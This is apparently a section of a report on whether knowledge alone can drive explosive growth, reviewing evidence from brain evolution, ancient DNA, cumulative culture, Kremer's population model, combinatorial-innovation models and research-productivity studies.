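Human brains roughly tripled in size over the two million years of the foraging era, so knowledge alone does not account for the slow growth of the foraging population. The expansion ended long before farming began about 12,000 years ago. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, around 300,000 years old, held brains of about modern size, and Simon Neubauer and colleagues (2018) found that the rounder modern shape had appeared by about 35,000 years ago. Anthropologists disagree about whether brains have since shrunk, but neither side reports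 an increase. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) reported a drop within the last few thousand years, while Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) re-examined the data and found none.

Brains could still have come to work better without growing, and ancient DNA gives some evidence on this. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern people. They looked for gene variants that became steadily more or less common in ways that migration and chance would not predict. They also calculated *polygenic scores*, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise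 came before about 2,000 years ago, and the score for brain volume showed no trend.

Population mixing alone does not seem to explain the result, because the signal for schooling reappeared when the researchers used genetic effects measured in East Asia, which has a separate population history. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports that a score for general cognition rose among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, while a score linked to language stayed level. The two samples probably overlap, so this only partly confirms the result.

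It is less clear which traits selection favoured. Researchers calibrated the scores in modern industrial societies, and there are no Bronze Age intelligence tests to check them against. Akbari and colleagues point out that many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on how the body handles food. The evidence also covers only one part of the world. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, note that such studies have largely been limited to Europe, whereas people also took up farming independently in China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. In the Near East, most of the measured change came after farming had begun, so farming may have caused it.

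Genetic change is much too slow to explain industrialization. Taken at face value, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years is about 11 IQ points, or a ninth of a point per century. The Flynn effect, the twentieth-century rise in test scores, was about 270 times faster. Genetic change is slow because selection on a typical variant is weak. The median selected variant in the study had a frequency of 13% and an advantage of 0.86% per generation. Under the study's model, 250 years of selection at that strength would raise its frequency to about 13.4%. Over roughly the same span, from 1750 to 2000, the world economy went from doubling in centuries to doubling in decades.

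Better food and health could have improved brains faster than genetic change could, but the timing does not fit the start of industrialisation. Studies of British soldiers' heights suggest that nutrition stagnated or worsened during parts of early industrialisation.

### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success to *cumulative culture*, in which each generation copies what the previous one learned and adds a little. Over enough generations, this produces techniques that no individual could have invented. People therefore depend on what he calls a collective brain. He told Harvard Magazine that individual brains grew mainly because people needed to acquire, store and organise so much cultural information. On this account, culture partly caused human intelligence, which makes the two hard to separate in the foraging era.

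His evidence includes European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha made into cakes, but apparently omitted the steps that made it safe. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died, while their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but had not inherited their recipe, which worked even for people who knew nothing about the enzyme.

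An experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) shows how a technique can improve in this way. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster by moving the weights, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to turn, and a well-placed imbalance gives it a push at the start. By the end of the chains, the wheels had become considerably faster. Participants also predicted which wheel in a pair would be faster, and the last people in the chains were no better at this than the first.

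In other chains, participants could also write down a theory for their successor. The wheels still improved, but participants' overall understanding did not. Someone who inherited a theory about one principle tended to understand that principle better and the other worse, because the theory led them to try fewer arrangements.

The wheel is a small example of knowledge growing alone in the strict sense, since one person of ordinary ability worked at a time. It is not an example of accelerating growth, because a wheel with four weights has a maximum speed, and gains must shrink as a chain approaches it. Other research suggests that understanding matters more for harder tasks. François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) reported that the ability to reason about mechanics predicted how well participants built on earlier work. Jacob Harris and colleagues (2021) found that Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania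 understood only some of the mechanics of their bows.

### Do larger groups sustain more complex technology?

If culture works like a collective brain, a larger population should be able to sustain more complex technology. Henrich proposed a mechanism in 2004 in which most learners copy an expert imperfectly and end up somewhat less skilled, but a few surpass the expert through luck or talent. A large population is more likely to contain such a person, whom the next generation can copy. In a small population, copying errors outweigh these improvements, and a difficult skill deteriorates or disappears.

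Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of group size with a computer game in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players could learn to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, made improvements more often and were more likely to keep both skills. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) found a similar result in image editing and knot-tying when learners could study five predecessors instead of one.

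In experiments with paper aeroplanes, by contrast, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) found no benefit from larger groups, and Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) found that designs improved when learners saw one or two earlier makers but not when they saw four. Too many examples may have overloaded people with little time to study them. The results are compatible if extra people help only when learners can identify the best work and have time to copy it.

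Evidence from real societies is equally mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) replied that among hunter-gatherers the environment often predicts toolkits better than population does. Henrich and others answered that the relevant population includes everyone with whom a group exchanges ideas. This is a fair point, but that population is hard to count, which makes the theory harder to test.

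### More people, more ideas

The human population grew from about 4 million at the start of farming to about 900 million in 1800. This is the main obstacle to crediting knowledge alone in the strict sense, because the number of minds rose along with the stock of knowledge. The economist Michael Kremer argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that each caused the other.

His model has three steps. In the first, people have ideas at the same rate however many of them there are, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore make technology improve twice as fast. If discovery capacity L is simply the number of people, and g is how inventive each of them is,

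dA/dt = g·L·A

In the second step, technology limits population. Output is A·L^α, where α is below 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less output than the last. When income per head rises above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back to that level. L is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times that of A.

The third step combines the other two. The growth rate of technology is g·L, so the growth rate of population is L times a constant, which means that

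dL/dt = c·L², where c = g/(1−α)

This is the report's equation with r = 2 if knowledge is measured by the number of people that technology can feed. Using Kremer's own measure, A, gives r = 4. He takes one third as a generous estimate of land's share of output, so doubling A feeds eight times as many people, who then raise A's percentage growth rate eightfold. The exponents differ because knowledge is measured on different scales for the same history, but both are above 1.

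Kremer also considered the case where existing knowledge doesn't help research, so each person adds a fixed amount of knowledge per year. With a constant population, r would be 0. But if the population grows as technology improves, its growth rate is proportional to L^(2/3), so r is about 1.67 on the population scale. A society can therefore approach a finite-time singularity even if its knowledge doesn't directly speed up research, as long as better technology keeps increasing its population.

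The last column of the table shows growth per billion people, which would be the same at every date if the simple model were exact. The figures come from Kremer's data.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year, per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
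| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies by a factor of about eight, while population varies by a factor of more than 1,000, so the model is roughly right over the long run but poor for any particular millennium. It also fails after the 1960s, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Kremer extended the model to allow for this, because the original version predicts an infinite population at a definite date.

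Population and technology have both grown over time, so they would tend to correlate even if neither affected the other. Kremer therefore compared places instead. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions, which could hold more people, should have developed more advanced technology. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with cities and elaborate calendars, had 0.36, and Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, had 0.026. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of the four regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24.

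*Discover's Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history. The Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, as Henrich's mechanism predicts for a small population, although they probably also invented a simple boat. The people of Flinders Island, which covers only 680 square kilometres, died out.

Odds of 1 in 24 are suggestive but weak evidence, because they come from a single ordering of four places. The Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could have produced both the larger population and the better technology. The model predicts population densities less well than it predicts their order. When Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his own estimate for 1500. Tasmania's density was also similar to Australia's,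 which Kremer attributes partly to Australia's deserts.

### How reliable are the population figures?

Most of Kremer's figures come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane describes the atlas's estimates before 1500 as little more than guesses for most countries. For 35% of countries, the atlas has the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected, so it is circular to use that total to find out what curve population followed.

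Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but this agreement is weak support because Guinnane notes that McEvedy and Jones made their world totals match earlier work largely by design. The bias may not favour Kremer, though, since McEvedy and Jones would have hidden any acceleration wherever they assumed a constant growth rate. It is safest to conclude that the early data cannot distinguish Kremer's steady acceleration from Hanson's sudden jumps between eras.

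The researcher David Roodman, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, says that the exact exponent matters less than whether it is above 1. His own estimate for world output since 10,000 BC is equivalent to an r of about 1.55. But when he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the 1820 level. He concludes that growth may have accelerated in episodes. In Hanson's version, r is 1 within each era, and a rare innovation then raises k. Hanson suggests that the innovation behind industry may have been a network of specialists who shared their results, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. Other explanations emphasise the growing number of ways to combine existing inventions.

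### Why did humans take off at all?

An earlier transition preceded both of these, when human capabilities began to change much faster than human genes. The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes it to humans passing on some of what they learn, whereas most of what other animals learn during their lives dies with them. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small changes a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He concludes that humans needed no sudden improvement in their brains, so their history is no reason to expect a sudden jump in the abilities of AI systems.

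The figure of 100,000 assumes that one change in a brain is worth as much as one generation of natural selection, and the figure of one part in 10,000 is a guess. The argument about transmission doesn't depend on either number. If each generation discovers 100 useful things and forgets half of all it knows, the stock of knowledge will level off at 200 things. If each generation forgets only 1%, the stock will level off at 10,000, although nobody has become any better at discovering things.

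Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers Pope's story too simple. Animals already passed on what they learned through means such as teaching and imitation. He notes that about a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. If better transmission offered such a large and easy advantage, it is odd that no other species developed it. Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which practices spread, vary and compete much as genes do. That process could have led to the use of fire, symbolic language and specialised work, any of which might have caused a sudden advance. Because nobody knows which of these mattered most, he does not think human history rules out sudden jumps in AI.

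Others think that some threshold of ability had to come first. Hanson writes that economic growth seems to have "awaited" a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Evidence from chimpanzees, which learn from each other to crack nuts with stones, supports this view. Julio Mercader and colleagues (2007) found chimpanzee nut-cracking stones in Ivory Coast that were about 4,300 years old, and the technique seems to have lasted since then without becoming much more complex. Copying alone is evidently not enough for knowledge to build up, although the missing ability might be language or more accurate imitation rather than better reasoning.

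Kremer's model may be enough to explain why people with brains of modern size lived for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed, a long wait that is one objection to any early threshold. The model would predict a very slow start even if the first *Homo sapiens* had been as able as people are today. At the 1960 rate of 0.67% per billion people, a population of one million grows by 0.00067% a year and takes about 75,000 years to double. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

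### Which sense of "knowledge alone" does history support?

History supports the claim that knowledge can produce a transition in the wide sense. Brains did not improve fast enough to cause industry, and better brains probably did not cause farming either, so the ability of each mind was close to fixed while the number of minds rose enormously. Because that number grew during both transitions, history does not show that knowledge can produce a transition in the strict sense.

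A large population was not sufficient either. In 1750 China had perhaps thirty times as many people as England, but the Industrial Revolution began in England. Kremer allows for this by letting inventiveness per person vary with income and institutions. Printing, patents and experimental method would all make the same number of people more productive, and all count as knowledge under the broad definition used here.

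The period since 1950 comes closer to testing the strict sense, because the link between technology and population has weakened. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and has roughly halved since. If r were well above 1 without help from population, the world economy should have kept accelerating. Hanson found that its growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003, and the latest doubling took longer than his figure of 15 years. The number of researchers has risen much faster than the population, but each has produced less growth on average, so even steady growth has required more and more of them.

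## Can combining existing ideas cause an explosion by itself?

Most inventions combine things that people already have. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press, and the first aeroplane was a glider with a petrol engine. Each discovery gives later inventors more to combine, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. The same number of researchers, with the same abilities, might therefore make discoveries at an ever faster rate, which would be growth through knowledge alone in the strict sense.

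### An example with 100 ideas

If a society has 100 ideas and tests every pair once, it tests 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). If 1% are useful, the society gains 49 ideas, ignoring fractions, and now has 149. These form 11,026 pairs, including the 4,950 it has already tested. Testing the others brings the total to 210 ideas. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a society that can test at most 10,000 pairs in each round.

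| Round | Ideas, with no limit on testing | Ideas, with at most 10,000 tests a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 319 | 310 |
| 4 | 607 | 410 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 510 |
| 6 | 18,888 | 610 |
| 7 | 1.8 million | 710 |
| 8 | 16 billion | 810 |

The limit makes no difference in the first two rounds, because fewer than 10,000 pairs are untested. In the third round there are 10,919, so the society tests 10,000 of them and finds 100 useful ideas. It finds another 100 in every later round. This is linear growth, with r = 0 in the equation dA/dt = k·A^r. The percentage growth rate falls from 32% in the fourth round to 1% by the hundredth. By then the society has about 10,000 ideas but has tested only 2% of the pairs they form.

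Even with unlimited testing, combination needs a critical mass of ideas to cause an explosion. Under the same rule, a society that starts with 50 ideas reaches 84 and stops. Each idea added to a stock of 50 creates 50 new pairs, which yield half a useful idea on average, so the chain of discoveries dies out. In a stock of 200, each new idea leads to two more on average.

### The theory of the adjacent possible

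The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Space shuttles, for example, were not in the adjacent possible until people had rockets. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, analyse an equation that counts these possibilities. With A for the number of items in existence, it reads

A(t+1) = (1 − μ)·A(t) + Σ αᵢ·C(A(t), i), for i = 2, 3, … up to A(t)

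A(t) is the number of items at one time step, and A(t+1) is the number at the next. The loss rate μ is the fraction of items that disappear in each step because people forget them or stop using them. C(A, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from A. For example, ten items can form C(10, 2) = 45 pairs and C(10, 3) = 120 triples. The coefficient αᵢ is the fraction of combinations of i items that produce something new in each step. It usually falls as i rises, because five things are harder to fit together than two. Σ adds up the results for pairs, triples and all larger combinations.

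Growth is much faster when items can combine in groups of any size than when they can combine only in pairs. Ten items form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and eleven form 2,036. If all combinations are equally likely to succeed, each new item at least halves the wait for the next one. Growth then eventually becomes faster than dA/dt = k·A^r for any fixed r.

Growth is still very slow at first. Suppose each combination has one chance in 10,000 of producing something in each step, and no items disappear. Cortês and colleagues calculate that two items take about 7,800 steps to become more than ten billion, while ten items take only 20 steps. Nearly all the time is therefore spent getting from two items to ten.

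Growth can also stay steady until just before an explosion. In another version, people modify single items as well as combining them. Modification adds 1% per step, and combinations succeed only once in a million tries. The total grows at an almost perfectly steady rate for about 200 steps, then explodes when it reaches about 17 items.

The equation never reaches infinity because it moves forward in time steps of fixed length and adds a finite number of items in each. Once the wait for the next item is shorter than a step, many items arrive in the same step.

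The result is different if new items can appear at any moment. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, proved that the number of items is then certain to become infinite in a finite time if none disappear. In one of their examples, this takes 242 units of time on average, starting from ten items. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, advise caution about such dates because the infinity comes from treating separate events as a smooth flow.

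Losses can prevent an explosion, but only above a critical rate. Starting with two items and a 1 in 100 chance that each combination produces a new one, the explosion takes 85 steps if there are no losses and 167 if 0.4% of items disappear in each step. If 1% disappear in each step, all items are eventually lost. In the equation, the number of items therefore eventually either explodes or falls to zero, although many real societies kept much the same tools for thousands of years.

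Another weakness is that the equation recounts the same combinations at every step. Cortês and colleagues can correct for this if every combination succeeds, and the correction makes little difference. They have no simple correction for the more realistic case in which most combinations fail, where recounting can determine whether growth explodes or stops. If the society with 50 ideas gained 1% of all its pairs in every round, including those it had already tested, it would go from 50 to 62, 80, 111 and 172, and then explode instead of stopping at 84. The long flat start also depends on recounting. Two items form only one pair, and if people could try that pair only once, at odds of 10,000 to 1 against success, growth would almost certainly end there.

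On a more favourable interpretation, αᵢ includes how often people try a combination as well as how often it works. Centuries may pass before anyone thinks of combining a promising pair. But then the number of trials per year rises with the number of combinations, and the equation has no term for the people who carry them out. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work.

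### The Industrial Revolution without a special cause

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. This version counts types of goods. People modify one good or combine up to four, and each possibility has a small, fixed chance of producing something more valuable. Koppl and colleagues argue that this process has continued unchanged since people first made composite tools, such as a stone blade bound to a handle, about 300,000 years ago. In their account, a takeoff was therefore certain to happen eventually, without any change in human ability, culture or institutions, and its location in England was largely an accident. Rulers who seize other people's goods discourage invention, but Koppl and colleagues think this only delays the takeoff.

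To compare the model with history, they put the number of goods into a standard equation for world output, along with capital and labour. With suitable settings, the results roughly follow estimates of world output from AD 1 to 2015. In a later book, *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Gatti and colleagues also apply the model to patent citations, and call the explosion inevitable once the process had begun.

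The match with world output is less impressive than it looks. A quantity that grows by 1% a year for 2,000 years stays below a tenth of its final size for about the first 1,770, so even ordinary exponential growth looks flat and then steep on a graph. Kremer's model, in which more people have more ideas, produces a similar curve. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, objects that Koppl and colleagues chose unrealistic settings to get the shape they wanted. The limit of four goods is an example, since even a pencil combines wood, paint, graphite, a brass ring and an eraser. The model also starts with oddly few types of goods, 50 or 88 in AD 1. Steel and colleagues, who share a co-author with the 2018 paper, estimate that people had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 3,000 years earlier.

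A more serious problem is how the model treats population. The output equation uses historical estimates of population, which rose from 170 million to more than seven billion, so much of the growth in output comes from population growth rather than combination. But the equation for new goods leaves population out. It therefore implies that an island with a few thousand people would take off on the same date as a continent with hundreds of millions, if both started with the same goods. Tasmania's history suggests otherwise, though its isolation also kept it from importing ideas.

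Diamond also complains that the model cannot explain why England industrialised first. Koppl and colleagues could answer that they set out to explain why industrialisation happened at all. But the time to an explosion is inversely proportional to the chance of success. If the process takes 300,000 years, a society with a 1% lower chance throughout would take off about 3,000 years later. So even if their model is right, differences in institutions could delay an industrial revolution from 1800 to 4800.

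### Models without an explosion

The economist Martin Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to produce better ones. Crossing two plants is easy, but finding out which offspring are worth keeping takes land, time and labour. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) concludes that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn a great many possible ideas into usable ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) notes that this model has so many possible combinations that their number has essentially no effect on the growth rate.

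Weitzman's society pays for development out of its output, so it can develop more ideas as it gets richer. Suppose the society with limited testing could test 48 pairs per idea every round, about its rate in the third round. Its stock of ideas would then grow by 48% a round, which is exponential growth (r = 1) but not an explosion. For this to count as growth from knowledge alone in the strict sense, the society would also have to expand testing without hiring anyone, by buying or inventing equipment that let each researcher do more tests.

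Old inventions may also stop being useful, which reduces the number of worthwhile combinations. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, assume that each invention combines m earlier ones, and that inventors use an old invention less and less as newer ones accumulate. If its usefulness fades gradually, in proportion to its age raised to the power −γ, the growth exponent is

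r = m·(1 − γ)

With pairs and no ageing, r is 2. With γ = 0.5, r falls to 1 and growth is only exponential. If each invention combines three earlier ones instead of two at the same γ, r rises to 1.5 and growth is explosive again. But if usefulness fades so fast that inventors practically never use ideas beyond a certain age, growth always becomes linear eventually. For example, if only the latest 200 ideas were still useful, they would form 19,900 pairs and yield at most 199 new ideas per round, however many ideas the society had ever had.

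Jones keeps the rapid growth in combinations but asks how good the best of them will be. He recalls that at an early seminar on the subject, the economist George Akerlof suggested that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream". In Jones's model, N ingredients make 2^N recipes, because each ingredient is either in a recipe or not. People use only the best recipe they have found. After they have tested K recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1 in K. For the same reason, record temperatures become rarer the longer people keep records.

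A coin-tossing game shows how this can cancel out the growth in combinations. Suppose that for each recipe you toss a coin until it lands tails, and the recipe's quality is the number of heads. Each extra point of quality is then half as common as the last. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best will score about 10. Twenty ingredients make about a thousand times as many recipes, but the best will score only about 20. For quality to grow exponentially, the number of ingredients must also grow exponentially, and in Jones's model that requires a growing number of researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls towards zero.

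This result depends on how quickly recipes become rarer as their quality rises, which nobody has measured. The table follows from Jones's formulas, and exceptionally good recipes are least rare in its bottom row. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve. A Pareto distribution, like that of city sizes, has even more extreme values.

| Distribution of quality | Researchers test the same number of recipes every year | The number they test each year grows exponentially | They test every recipe from an exponentially growing set of ingredients |
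|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or exponential | growth fades | growth fades | exponential growth |
| Lognormal | growth fades | growth fades | faster than exponential |
| Pareto | growth fades | exponential growth | faster still |

The last column shows that Jones has not ruled out an explosion, since a lognormal distribution would restore faster-than-exponential growth. But if researchers can test only a fixed number of recipes per year, growth fades in every row. Jones finds that a more extreme distribution would give exponential growth even with a fixed number of tests per year, but he considers it unrealistic, partly because it implies far more inequality in firm size than exists.

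Researchers might avoid most of this testing if they could predict which combinations will work. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models this possibility. If A ideas exist, each researcher knows A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. For example, if A is 10,000 and φ is 0.5, a researcher knows 100 ideas, which form about 10^30 combinations. The parameter θ measures how far researchers can turn extra combinations into extra discoveries.

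When the stock of ideas grows from 10,000 to 40,000, each researcher knows 200 ideas instead of 100. If θ is 0, discoveries per year only double, and the growth exponent r equals φ, which is below 1. If θ is 0.1, discoveries per year increase about a thousandfold.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls to zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of searching them. A better method, such as AI that predicts which molecules are worth testing, can raise θ and speed up growth for a time but does not change the long-run growth rate. If θ stayed above zero, even slightly, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit. They acknowledge that their assumption is attractive partly because it avoids this outcome, which would make the model break down. The model itself provides no evidence that search must fail in this way.

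### Evidence from patents

Combination is common among patented inventions. Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas (2013), as summarised by Jones, found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. They also found that more than 80% of the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This is some evidence against rapid ageing, although a technology can remain in use long after most of the individual inventions in it are obsolete.

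Combining more ideas has not clearly made new kinds of technology appear faster. Bellina and colleagues compared the number of US patents with the number of codes that examiners use to classify them. Patents grew exponentially from about 1900, but the number of codes grew linearly until 1980. Many patents therefore seem to rearrange known components without adding a new kind of component for later inventors. In the 100-ideas example, by contrast, every useful pair becomes a new idea that can itself be combined in the next round. The comparison between patents and codes is only approximate, because the patent office decides when a technology is different enough to need its own code.

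Solé and colleagues estimated the growth exponent from the same kind of records, by comparing the rate of new patents with the total so far. They put it at about 1 during the Industrial Revolution and about 0.5 for most of the period after that. For the last few decades before 2010, they give both 1.5 and 2. Their fit to the years after 1980 implies an infinite number of patents in 2027, but the US patent office granted a fairly steady 310,000 to 355,000 standard patents a year between 2019 and 2024. The earlier acceleration may be partly due to changes in the office's policies, which Solé and colleagues say affected the data. The number of researchers was also rising, so even a reliable exponent above 1 would not show that combining ideas caused the acceleration.

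A similar objection applies to Koppl and colleagues' match with patent citations. Diamond points out that patent examiners, rather than applicants, add about 40% of the citations. The citations therefore reflect office practice and search software as well as what inventors combined.

Jones interprets the rise in patents and publications as support for his model. If better recipes quickly become rare, most new ideas are small improvements, so steady growth requires more of them every year. In older models where each idea brings a large improvement, a constant number of ideas each year is enough. The rise fits Jones's model, but it could also mean that people now patent or publish smaller ideas than they used to.

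### Can testing ever be free?

Whether combining existing ideas can cause an explosion by itself depends mainly on whether testing the combinations takes work. If it doesn't, a society past the critical mass can use every combination it has, and growth can explode unless old ideas become obsolete or better ones become rare fast enough to prevent it. If testing must be done by a fixed number of people with limited capacity, extra combinations only add to the backlog of untested ideas.

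Choosing better candidates yields more ideas per round but does not remove the limit on testing. Suppose the society with 10,000 tests a round learns to pick more promising pairs, so that 10% of its tests succeed instead of 1%. It now gains 1,000 ideas a round instead of 100. With perfect judgement it would gain 10,000, the maximum possible with that many tests. Growth would be up to a hundred times faster than before but still linear, because better selection raises k in the equation and leaves r at 0.

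To raise r, knowledge must also increase the number of tests each researcher can run. If each doubling of the stock of knowledge doubles that number, and the success rate stays the same, r is 1. If each doubling more than doubles the number of tests, r is above 1, and a fixed number of researchers could produce an explosion for as long as that lasted. Better instruments and computers do increase the number of tests, sometimes enormously, so this is conceivable.

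However, most inventions have to pass several kinds of test, and the slowest one limits the overall pace. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) reported that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, while the number of new drugs per dollar of research continued to fall. Each promising drug still needed years of trials in patients. Testing is faster in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check a proof or run a program in seconds.

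## Does discovery keep its pace when the number and ability of researchers stay fixed?

A discovery can make the next one easier by supplying a new tool or method, or harder by leaving fewer easy discoveries to make. If the second effect is stronger, progress will keep slowing as long as the number and ability of researchers stay fixed. Economists have tried to find out which effect is stronger by comparing growth with the amount of research behind it.

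### The idea production function

Their usual starting point is the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Economists usually measure discovery capacity, L, by the number of researchers, and δ covers anything else that affects how much each researcher finds, such as the quality of institutions. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much, but if λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as much.

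The exponent β describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β is 0, this rate does not depend on how much people already know. If β is between 0 and 1, the same researchers add more each year, but the additions shrink as a percentage of existing knowledge. If β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too. With L fixed, the growth exponent r equals 1 − β, so knowledge alone, in the strict sense, can explode only if β is negative.

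In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which β is 0 and λ is 1. Like Kremer's model, it assumes that any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers to run it, but someone has to write it only once. In Romer's model, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer considered the possibility that discovery gets harder as knowledge accumulates, but saw "no evidence from recent history" for it (quoted in Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*). Even if he was right, a fixed research force would not cause a singularity-like transition, because the growth rate would never rise.

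Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously while economic growth had not sped up. He concluded that β is positive, which means growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise notes that even exponential growth is impossible in his equation when L is constant.

Suppose that β is 3 and knowledge starts out growing at 2% a year. With L fixed, dA/dt is then proportional to 1/A², which means that A³ rises by the same amount every year. A 2% rise in A is about a 6% rise in A³, so after t years

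A = A0·(1 + 0.06t)^(1/3)

where A0 is the initial stock. The first doubling takes about 117 years, compared with 35 in Romer's model, and the second takes about 930 more. By the end of the first doubling, growth has fallen to 0.25% a year. There is no upper limit to A, but the third doubling takes about 7,500 years. To keep growth at 2%, the number of researchers would have to rise by 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years.

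### Has research become less productive?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured *research productivity*, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio should stay constant if Romer was right. A revised version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, reached the same main conclusion.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Unlike a headcount of researchers, this measure includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers, because they earn less.

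The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort by chip companies and their suppliers rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate at the end as at the beginning. The fall ranges from eightfold to 26-fold, depending on which companies' research is included. Counting only Intel's research would give a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

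Bloom and colleagues compared growth in crop yields per acre with public and private research spending. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn and soybean seeds increased more than 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, yet yields grew no faster.

Pharmaceutical research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell to a fifth of its 1970 level. For cancer, lower death rates saved an estimated eight or more years of life per 100,000 people for each clinical trial published in 1985, but just over one year for each trial published in 2006.

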